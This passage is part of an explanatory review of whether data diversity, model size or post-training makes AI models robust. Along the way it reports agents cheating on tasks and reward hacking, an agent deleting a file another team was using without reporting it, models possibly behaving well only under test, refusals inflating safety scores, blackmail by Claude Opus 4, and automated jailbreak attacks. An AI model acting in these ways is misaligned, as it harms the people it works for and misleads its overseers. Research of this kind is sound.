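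A cleaner test changes the amount of variety and nothing else about where the data comes from. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with small transformers trained on linear regression. The model receives up to 16 pairs of an input x and an output y, and has to predict the output for each new input. Each input is a list of eight random numbers, and a hidden list of eight weights, w, determines the outputs:

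y = w · x + noise

Each list of weights is a separate task. In pretraining, every sequence of pairs comes from one of M fixed tasks, with fresh inputs and noise each time. Raventós and colleagues then test the model on new tasks. Its parameters no longer change, so it has to infer the new task's weights from the examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning.

They compare the model with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks. It assumes that no other tasks exist and averages the M lists of weights, giving more influence to those that fit the prompt:

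influence of task i ∝ exp(−Σ(y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ²)

Here w_i is the list of weights for training task i, the sum runs over the pairs in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression has the lowest possible error on new tasks. It ignores the training tasks and estimates the weights from the prompt alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the inputs in the prompt, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The σ²I term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

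Suppose each task has a single weight, which is 1 or 3 in the training tasks and 5 in a new task. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments. If the prompt contains the pair x = 1, y = 5, the memorising predictor estimates the weight as almost exactly 3, the closest training weight, and further examples cannot raise the estimate above 3. Ridge regression estimates 5 / 1.25 = 4 from the same pair, and 4.92 after 16 such pairs.

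With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. It did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression.

To find the threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences from each. The extra data helped only when the tasks were diverse enough. With 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, it made the model less like ridge regression, and therefore worse on new tasks, while with 2¹⁵ (32,768) it made the model more like ridge regression.

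The result is surprising because the memorising predictor always has the lowest training error. A model above the threshold does worse on its training objective than it could, and solves new tasks as a result. The threshold also roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

Larger models needed at least as much task diversity as smaller ones. The threshold for a smaller transformer was only 2¹¹ to 2¹² tasks, and making that transformer wider or deeper raised it. For the standard model, extra width made no difference. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a related experiment, where widening the network from 32 to 512 units raised the transition point from about 32 tasks to about 390. Adding tasks in that experiment left less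 data for each one, and this drop in data per task drove the transition more than the number of tasks did.

### Breadth and the return of memorisation

A model can be trained on many tasks that are all very similar. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, represented each task as a point on a sphere and trained transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of a central point. When the angle was below about 120°, the models did well only on tasks from the region they had trained on. Above 120°, they did well across the whole sphere, including on tasks almost directly opposite the central point. The threshold was the same for models with two, three and ten layers.

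A limit of 120° still permits three quarters of an ordinary sphere, and about 94% of the sphere in the ten dimensions used in the main experiments. The models did extrapolate, but from a training set that already covered most of the possible tasks.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying both the angle and the number of tasks. Models trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside their training region, while those trained on many similar tasks succeeded inside the region but failed outside it. Only models trained on many tasks spread over a wide region succeeded everywhere. The researchers also cite others who found that transformers fail when the inputs change instead of the tasks, so diversity of one kind may not protect against every shift.

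The number of tasks may matter mainly because a larger sample reflects the full range of tasks more faithfully. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, analysed the regression problem with kernel methods, simpler models whose learning they could predict mathematically. As the amount of data grew, these models first learned the average training task, then came close to ridge regression, and finally memorised the training tasks by picking up finer statistical details of that particular set. When Turnbull and Simon removed such details without changing the number of tasks, transformers took much longer to memorise. They conclude that what matters is how closely the training tasks match the normal distribution from which new tasks are drawn.

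If generalisation is a stage on the way to memorisation, it may not last. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced the effect of task diversity in regression, classification and a problem about drawing balls from urns. With a moderate number of tasks, their transformers learned to generalise and later lost the ability. They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity:

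log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × (L_gen − L_mem) − log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

N is the number of training steps. L_gen and L_mem are the errors of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks, and K_gen and K_mem are their complexities. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' behaviour. Early in training, N is small, so the transformers behave more like the generalising predictor, which is simpler. As N grows, they shift towards the memorising predictor, which has the lower error. Each extra task adds more to memorise, which raises K_mem and delays this shift. Wider models had a smaller penalty for complexity, so they memorised more readily.

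Raventós and colleagues found that models above the threshold kept moving towards ridge regression throughout training. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute what this means. In their regression experiments with 256 or 512 tasks, the models still generalised after all 100,000 steps, but they also approached the memorising predictor, and faster than they approached ridge regression. They think most such models would eventually memorise, though this could take an extremely long time.

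Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, suggest that some models would never switch from generalising to memorising. They trained transformers on sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, and found two thresholds in the number of rules that generate the sequences. Between the thresholds, models generalised and later memorised. Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that above the higher threshold, generalisation lasts indefinitely because the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve the individual rules.

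### Task diversity in other data

Regression on random numbers is far from most uses of AI, but real tables give a similar result. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained transformers to predict one column of a table from others, with completed rows as examples in the prompt. Each choice of target and input columns is a separate task. They kept the table the same and varied only the number of training tasks. Performance on unrelated tables was barely better than guessing with five tasks but good with tens of thousands, and this held for all the tables they tried.

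Shaheen and colleagues trained a model on only a single table about colleges, and it nearly matched random forests, a standard method, on two large benchmarks. The model still came close when they removed more than 70% of the table's rows, but removing about 70% of the columns cut its performance to roughly that of a linear model. Columns matter more because they determine the number of possible tasks, which is about 5,000 for a table with 10 columns and over 10 million for one with 20.

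Which tasks a model trains on also matters. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on up to 16 tasks with whole numbers, then gave them 20 examples of a new task, which was to find the number before a given one. A model trained on eight tasks reached 72% accuracy. One of those tasks was to find the number after a given one, and without it accuracy fell to 17%. Training on all 16 tasks gave only 21%, or 36% with twice as many training steps. All the main models trained for the same number of steps, so those with more tasks had less practice at each. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that training on many tasks helps less when a closely related task is missing or the model gets too little practice at each task.

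### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Variety can also affect which goal a model pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

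Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the rewards favoured neither. In a further test, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

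The training levels were already varied, since a program generates each layout. That variety taught the agent to cope with unfamiliar obstacles, but the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and those agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

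A little variety was less effective in a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese. Mice trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Widening the area where the cheese could appear improved results, but the mice still relied on location until the area was quite large.

CoinRun is evidence for diverse training in general, not for diverse pretraining specifically, because the agents learned entirely by reinforcement learning. A supporter of the post-training view could cite the same result as a reason to vary the situations used in post-training. Pretraining on documents about how AI systems behave is meant to influence a model's goals before post-training.

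### How variety discourages shortcuts

CLIP, the regression models and the CoinRun agents all fit the same explanation, that variety breaks coincidences a model could otherwise rely on. The evidence is most direct in CoinRun, where moving the coin makes an agent that always runs right miss some rewards. In the regression experiments, relying on the training tasks keeps working as their number grows, but it becomes harder to learn. For CLIP, the explanation is inferred, because Fang and colleagues compared whole datasets and did not remove particular coincidences.

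A few counterexamples do not always stop a model from relying on a coincidence in its training data. The standard bird classifier of Sagawa and colleagues still relied on the background, although its training images included a few waterbirds on land. This result probably differs from CoinRun because a network can easily memorise a few dozen photographs, while an agent that faces constantly changing levels has to learn something that works in all of them.

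## The case for post-training

Base models learn to imitate their training text, which contains both good and bad behaviour. A larger model imitates the text more accurately, and more diverse text gives a model more kinds of behaviour to imitate. Neither change selects the behaviour developers want, so advocates of post-training argue that later training should do this.

### What imitation leaves open

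In pretraining, a language model adjusts its parameters to lower its average loss on the training text:

loss = −average of log P(next token | preceding tokens)

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is equivalent to bringing the model's probabilities as close as possible to those of the text. Suppose a medical question appears many times in the training data and 30% of the replies are wrong. A model that imitated the data perfectly would also answer wrongly 30% of the time. Making the model larger moves its error rate closer to 30%, not to zero, and adding more varied text helps only if the new replies are better.

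In pretraining, a model learns the statistics of language, while its users want help with a particular task. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch. The blackmail by Claude Opus 4 may be an example, if the model was imitating stories about AI.

A base model can behave well if the prompt resembles a careful author's work, but users don't reliably write such prompts, and an attacker can write one that resembles worse text. Developers can also change the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did. They then select the desired behaviour during pretraining instead of afterwards, but they still need a way to decide what that behaviour is.

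Post-training offers two main ways to make that selection. SFT gives the model good answers to imitate. RLHF tries to infer what people want from their judgements, which is useful when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, as with humour. It assumes that a single number can represent how good an answer is, and that a neural network can learn to predict that number.

### The RLHF objective

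RLHF starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, r, usually under the assumption that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores one point more, its chance is 73%.

The language model then trains to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_start(·|x))]

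Here π is the model in training, x is a prompt from a fixed set of training prompts, and y is the model's answer. E stands for an average over those prompts and answers, so the first term is the average score from the reward model. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π_start, the model at the beginning of this stage, which has usually already had SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved:

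KL = Σ_y π(y|x) × ln(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

The penalty is zero if the model hasn't changed, and β sets the size of the penalty for each unit of change. Developers include it because the reward model is most reliable on answers similar to the ones people compared. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange answers that get high scores but that people would dislike.

In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0, and the starting model gives each half the time. If the trained model always gives the good answer, its average reward is 1 and its KL divergence from the starting model is ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.5, J is then 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the unchanged model. But J is highest, at 0.72, when the model gives the good answer about 88% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises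 this optimal share to more than 99.9%.

These figures come from the general solution for a single prompt:

π_best(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the starting model assigns an answer zero probability, RLHF in this form leaves it at zero however high the reward. It therefore changes how often a model gives answers it could already give, which fits the idea that pretraining supplies the abilities and post-training selects among them.

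The objective doesn't constrain behaviour on prompts outside the training set. All its terms, including the KL penalty, are averaged over only the training prompts, so two models that answer those prompts identically have the same J even if one behaves terribly everywhere else. Developers can add prompts on which the current model fails, as in adversarial training, but the set will still be tiny compared with everything a user might type.

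The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how changes to its parameters carry over. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the reward model can also assign the wrong score to inputs unlike those it learned from. Good behaviour may fail to transfer, as with Claude 4's chat-based harmlessness training, which did not cover agents well. The formula alone therefore cannot show that post-training makes a model robust to distribution shift, so the argument depends on experiments.

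### InstructGPT

The best-known early result came from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI described in 2022 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers and then applied RLHF. People preferred the answers of the version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

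Post-training thus mattered more to these people than a size difference of over a hundredfold. The result is weaker evidence about distribution shift, because most of the test prompts were requests from OpenAI's customers, like many of the training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did see some transfer. The models could often follow instructions about code or in languages other than English, although both were rare in the fine-tuning data. The evidence for this was mainly individual examples rather than systematic measurement.

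### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI ran a much more direct test in 2026. Earlier work had found that training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* examines whether good behaviour can spread the same way.

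They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. They combined these with twelve domains, such as medicine, law, engineering, mathematics and creative writing. A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of one trait and one domain, along with criteria for judging the answer.

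In one engineering conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes, which would mean installing new firmware while most of the robots are working. To meet the criteria, an answer should avoid updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change. If an update is unavoidable, the answer should limit it to a few robots on their chargers, include a way to abort, and state the remaining risk. Neither refusing to help nor doing exactly what the director asked would meet these criteria.

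Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained two copies of the same model with the same amount of computation. The baseline received only OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data. For the other copy, they replaced 5% of that mix with the new conversations. Both copies had the same size and pretraining, so those factors can't explain a difference between them.

On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. This was expected because the test closely resembled the training. The more important results came from 53 evaluations on deception, cheating, safety, health and other subjects, which other researchers or OpenAI teams had built independently of the trait dataset. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

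With 53 comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, 30 gains and 3 regressions were significant. The other 20 differences were too uncertain to count either way, so the figure of 44 out of 53 makes the benefit look more consistent than the evidence supports.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the conversations themselves had produced the gains. They trained a third copy on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations, this copy showed no significant improvement over the baseline, while the model rewarded for beneficial behaviour improved significantly on seven. This strongly supports the post-training view, because both models saw the same situations, so breadth of data was not enough to produce the gains.

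The trained model made these gains without losing ability. It scored 76.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for the baseline, and 30.5% on a test of realistic software engineering, compared with 23.4%.

### The health-only condition

The training conversations covered twelve domains, so some evaluations may have resembled them. To reduce the overlap, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model using only health conversations for the 5% of data they replaced. They then tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

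This is the study's clearest test of transfer. The health-only model did better than the baseline on 17 of the 19 evaluations, and 14 gains and one regression were significant after the same statistical correction. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points, which can't be compared with the main experiment's 9.1 points because the two sets of evaluations differ.

Among the results described individually, the largest gain was on coding tasks with no honest solution, where a model can only cheat or admit failure. The score on these tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, with higher scores meaning better behaviour. The score on a test of deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The score on a broad test of misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

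In the reverse experiment, a model trained only on trait conversations from outside health and science still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, some of which used criteria written by doctors.

How far a test is from the training data depends on what is compared. A health conversation in which a model is rewarded for retracting a medical citation it cannot verify looks little like a coding task, but both test honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as part of their hypothesis that many kinds of aligned behaviour depend on a few general tendencies. A model that acquires one of these tendencies from health conversations would then show it elsewhere.

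Their own evidence for such tendencies is modest. They tested whether OpenAI models that did well on one alignment evaluation also did well on others, using 13 models and 33 evaluations. The average correlation was 0.107, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is weak, though more than chance would produce, and it fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for the models' general ability. A single shared factor accounted for 28% of the variation between models, compared with 15–21% in randomly shuffled scores.

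### Refusals and awareness of tests

A model can score well on many safety tests just by refusing more often. The main model did refuse more than the baseline on a set of alignment evaluations (23.9% against 13.2%). In everyday conversations, the refusal rate nearly doubled from 1.5% to 2.7%, but remained low.

To see whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases where both models answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gains were largest on the researchers' own seven trait tests and averaged about 0.06 on the other 13. The two models scored almost the same on tests of scheming and of deceptive reasoning, so refusals may account for much of the improvement on those tests. Refusing can be the right response in such tests, but developers learn less from a refusal about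 how the model will behave when it goes ahead with a task.

The trained model might also have become better at recognising tests and behaving well only during them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 points on the other 37. Awareness of tests could explain part of that difference, but ordinary requests may also give a model fewer opportunities to misbehave. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't rule out awareness of tests as a contributing factor.

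They also tested whether the training had merely taught the model to hide its misbehaviour, using a second model to check the first one's written reasoning for signs of it. The second model detected problems at least as well in the trained model as in the baseline. On coding tasks with no honest solution, however, the same check found misbehaviour about as often in the main model (47%) as in the baseline (50%), although the main model had scored better on the study's usual measure of cheating on such tasks.

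### Resistance to harmful prompts and fine-tuning

Good behaviour may also disappear when someone tries to change it. Jagadeesh and colleagues began some health and mental-health evaluations with a prompt that told the model to act as a bad medical adviser. The average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the baseline and from 0.455 to 0.336 for the model with trait training. A prompt describing a helpful adviser improved both models by about the same amount, so trait training had not made the model less responsive to instructions in general.

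Harmful fine-tuning is a more severe test because it changes the model's parameters. The researchers fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had been through trait training, which uses reinforcement learning, and the other had not yet started it.

| Evaluation | Change without reinforcement learning | Change after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
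| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Broad misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models became much worse at giving medical advice, which was the purpose of the fine-tuning. On the three evaluations outside health, however, the model with trait training lost 0.26 less on average than the other model.

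This comparison cannot show that the beneficial traits protected the stronger model. The weaker model skipped the whole reinforcement learning stage, not just the 5% of trait conversations, so a long period of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the evidence preliminary. A fair test would apply the same harmful fine-tuning to the baseline from their main experiment.

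The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model many personas, or characters it can imitate, and that reinforcement learning can make one of them harder to dislodge. If so, the method could entrench a harmful persona as well as a good one. They also want tests with stronger attacks, longer fine-tuning and more model families. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because it relies on OpenAI's model, its standard training data and many internal evaluations.

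### Cheating by leading models' agents

Differences between released models also suggest that training methods matter. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

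Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

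| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise enough that the order of the best models could easily change. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

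These are all capable models from leading developers, and their pretraining was presumably broad. If size and breadth were enough to prevent cheating, the rates should be much closer together. The rates also vary within a single company, from 8.0% to 62.8% among Google's models.

Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of such differences, because it can teach cheating as well as discourage it. If a training task has a loophole, a model may learn to exploit it for a high reward instead of solving the problem. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore advises developers to design their training tasks carefully. A company that closes more loopholes, or penalises their use, could produce a more honest agent even if its pretraining is no better than its competitors'.

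But the tracker cannot isolate the effect of post-training, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and release date. For instance, Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation than the Gemini 4 models, so its high rate could have several causes. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, but outsiders don't know how closely each company's training resembled the test scenarios.

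The ranking also depends on the kind of failure. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A low rate of cheating therefore doesn't show that a model is robust in general.

Comparing two models built on the same base comes closer to isolating the effect of post-training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same size and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 then had SFT and reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning, on problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero cheated substantially more often, so in this case the choice of post-training made the behaviour worse.

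## Does size help in the worst case or only on average?

Most of the evidence that scale helps concerns average accuracy, which usually rises with model size both before and after a natural shift. But average accuracy can rise while accuracy in one group falls, and an attacker needs only a few inputs on which the model fails. In studies of deliberate attacks and of the groups on which models perform worst, larger models are sometimes more robust than smaller ones, sometimes equally robust and sometimes less so, depending largely on their training.

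### Larger networks and rare groups

Larger networks can rely more heavily on a spurious correlation than smaller ones, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). They used the photographs of birds whose background usually matches their species, and the photographs of celebrities among whom blond men are rare. To stop the common groups from dominating, they divided the loss on each image by its group's share of the training data:

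training loss = average of (loss on an image / share of that image's group)

Weighting the groups equally gives a group with 1% of the images as much influence on training as a group with 50%. Without this weighting, error in the worst group was high at every model size.

With the weighting, small models did much better than large ones on the worst group. On hair colour, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of that group's test images. Networks wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%, although their average error was lower. On the bird task, Sagawa and colleagues kept the network that processes the image fixed and varied the size of the classifier on top of it. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, for a classifier with 90 features. Classifiers large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

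The large models made no mistakes on the rare groups in training, apparently because they had memorised those images. A small model lacks the capacity to do this, so it can reduce its heavily weighted errors on rare groups only by learning features that work for every group. A large model can instead use the shortcut for most images and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that, among the solutions that fit the training data, training tends to find one that requires little memorisation.

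They tested this idea on artificial data with 3,000 training points, where a misleading cue agreed with the right answer 90% of the time. A model that relied on the cue would have to memorise about 300 exceptions. The genuine feature was much noisier, and even the best rule based on it alone would misclassify about 16% of the points, so a model that relied on it would have to memorise about 480. The cue required less memorisation, and large models did seem to use it. Their worst-group error was around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

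When the groups were equal in size, the cue was wrong for 1,500 points, so relying on it no longer reduced how much a model had to memorise. Large models then did better than small ones in the worst group. They also did better when noise replaced the misleading cue. Size therefore did harm only when the data were unbalanced and the shortcut was informative.

Discarding images from the common groups until all groups are the same size also removes most of the harm. A large model trained on the balanced data, less than 5% of the total, did about as well on average and in the worst group as a small model trained on all of it. This fits poorly with the scale view, because developers normally enlarge a model and its dataset together, and here the large model had a low worst-group error only when most of the data was removed.

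A developer who looks only at average accuracy may not notice that a model relies on a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that this reliance can lower the error on data like the training data. The model with the best average accuracy may therefore be one that relies on such a correlation.

### Fine-tuning pretrained models

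Size looks more helpful when developers start from a pretrained model, as they usually do today. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters on the bird and celebrity datasets, online comments (some of them toxic) and sentence pairs (some of them contradictory). Larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, provided the classes were suitably balanced. The gains reached 12 percentage points among models that fitted all their training data and 40 points among models that did not.

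Balancing classes is easier than balancing groups because developers can, for example, include equal numbers of blond and non-blond people without knowing who is a man or a woman. But the results depend heavily on how they balance the classes. One method discards examples from the larger class. This worked well for the celebrities because the only rare group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so its share grew. It worked badly for the birds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, so the method discarded landbirds, including some of the few photographed over water.

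Another method keeps all the data and shows the smaller class more often. The model then sees the same few rare examples repeatedly and can memorise them. On the celebrity and comment datasets, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training runs with this method. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on the bird and comment datasets by combining the two methods, first discarding some of the larger class and then showing the smaller one more often.

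Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, a larger model's worst-group accuracy was about the same as a smaller model's, or lower. It fell most clearly on the comments. Even with good balancing, worst-group accuracy on the comments fell a little once models were large enough to fit all the training data, while it kept rising on the birds and celebrities. LaBonte and colleagues do not know why. Their results fit the earlier explanation reasonably well, since size did the most harm where a model could memorise rare examples. The results also show that pretraining and balanced classes can often prevent this harm.

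### Misleading cues in vision-language models

Both studies trained models on data with a known bias. But many people use models like CLIP without further training, so any shortcut comes from pretraining. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models of this kind, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models came from 16 families and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion samples.

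The rank correlation between model size and accuracy, which measures how closely the models' order by size matched their order by accuracy, was 0.68 for ordinary ImageNet accuracy and 0.48 for worst-group accuracy on the celebrity dataset. On UrbanCars, a harder test with two misleading cues, it was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

UrbanCars asks whether a car is an urban or a country type. Its makers pasted each car onto an urban or country background and added a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. A jeep in a city street next to a traffic light is a country car with both cues against it. Sarridis and colleagues compared accuracy according to which cues agreed with the answer:

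| Cues | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the answer | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background misleads | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object misleads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both mislead | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models seem to be better at using context, which helps when the context is right. When both cues were misleading, size made little difference. The correlation was still positive (0.16), so these figures don't show that larger models were worse on such images. The amount of training data was a much more consistent predictor than size.

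These models differ in many ways besides size, so Sarridis and colleagues also looked at 11 sets of models that shared a family, a training dataset and image settings. They compared every smaller model with every larger one in the same set, for a total of 26 comparisons. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of them, by an average of 2.6 points. But its worst-group accuracy averaged 0.6 points lower for the celebrities and 4.2 points lower for UrbanCars.

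The UrbanCars average is a poor guide to any particular model. The larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, and the differences were often large. In one set, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as size increased. In another, it went from 72.8% to 48.8% to 70.0% to 78.4%. The comparisons also overlap, because a set of four models produces six comparisons. Size seems to have no dependable effect on this test. With a different set of prompts, the overall correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak.

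Ordinary accuracy is not a good substitute for measuring the worst group either. Two of the models scored about 83% on ImageNet, but one had a worst-group accuracy of 86.4% on UrbanCars and the other 31.2%.

### Automated attacks on language models

Automated searches can also find failures outside any group that researchers have defined. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem suggests that a model must be large to resist such searches, but not that size is enough.

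Howe and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia figures are slightly below the models' usual sizes because the researchers replaced the part that predicts tokens with a smaller part that chooses a label. They fine-tuned the models on 20,000 examples of each of six classification tasks:

- recognising spam
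- judging whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer

Of these tasks, Qwen2.5 was used for only the first four. A seventh task used the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and measured whether an attack could get them to answer harmful requests they had refused.

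Even tiny models do well on most of these classification tasks before an attack, so models of very different sizes can be compared. On the spam task, the smallest Pythia model was at least 98% accurate and the largest at least 99%. A large difference under attack is therefore unlikely to come from a difference in ordinary ability.

Without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. Size made no difference on word length. The attack succeeded more often on spam against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In Qwen2.5, size seemed to help with film reviews and harmlessness, but not with spam and not clearly with helpfulness.

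The result was clearer for the chat versions of Qwen2.5, where larger models were consistently harder to attack. But these models had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it. The result is therefore evidence about size combined with post-training.

Attacking a larger model also takes more computation, because the search has to run the model many times. The researchers therefore expressed the attacker's computation as a share of each model's pretraining computation. Larger models usually remained somewhat harder to attack by this measure, though not on every task.

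### Adversarial training at different sizes

Developers rarely release a model without some safety training, so it is more useful to know how size affects a model that has been trained to resist attack. Howe and colleagues trained their models in rounds. In each round, they ran the automated search against the current version of the model, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn partly from this pool and partly from ordinary data. They favoured attacked examples that were recent or that the model still got wrong.

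Each round has to attack the current model because old attacks stop working as the model improves. The search also became stronger each round, or it would soon have found almost nothing to train on. The ordinary data keeps the model from getting worse at its original task, and accuracy on normal inputs usually held steady or improved.

Adversarial training worked for models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. It succeeded less than 10% of the time after training that used only a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation.

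Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer examples, to become equally robust. They needed more computation in total, because each round uses more computation for a larger model. The better choice of size depends on whether a developer is short of adversarial examples or of processors. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it, but adversarial training did not widen it.

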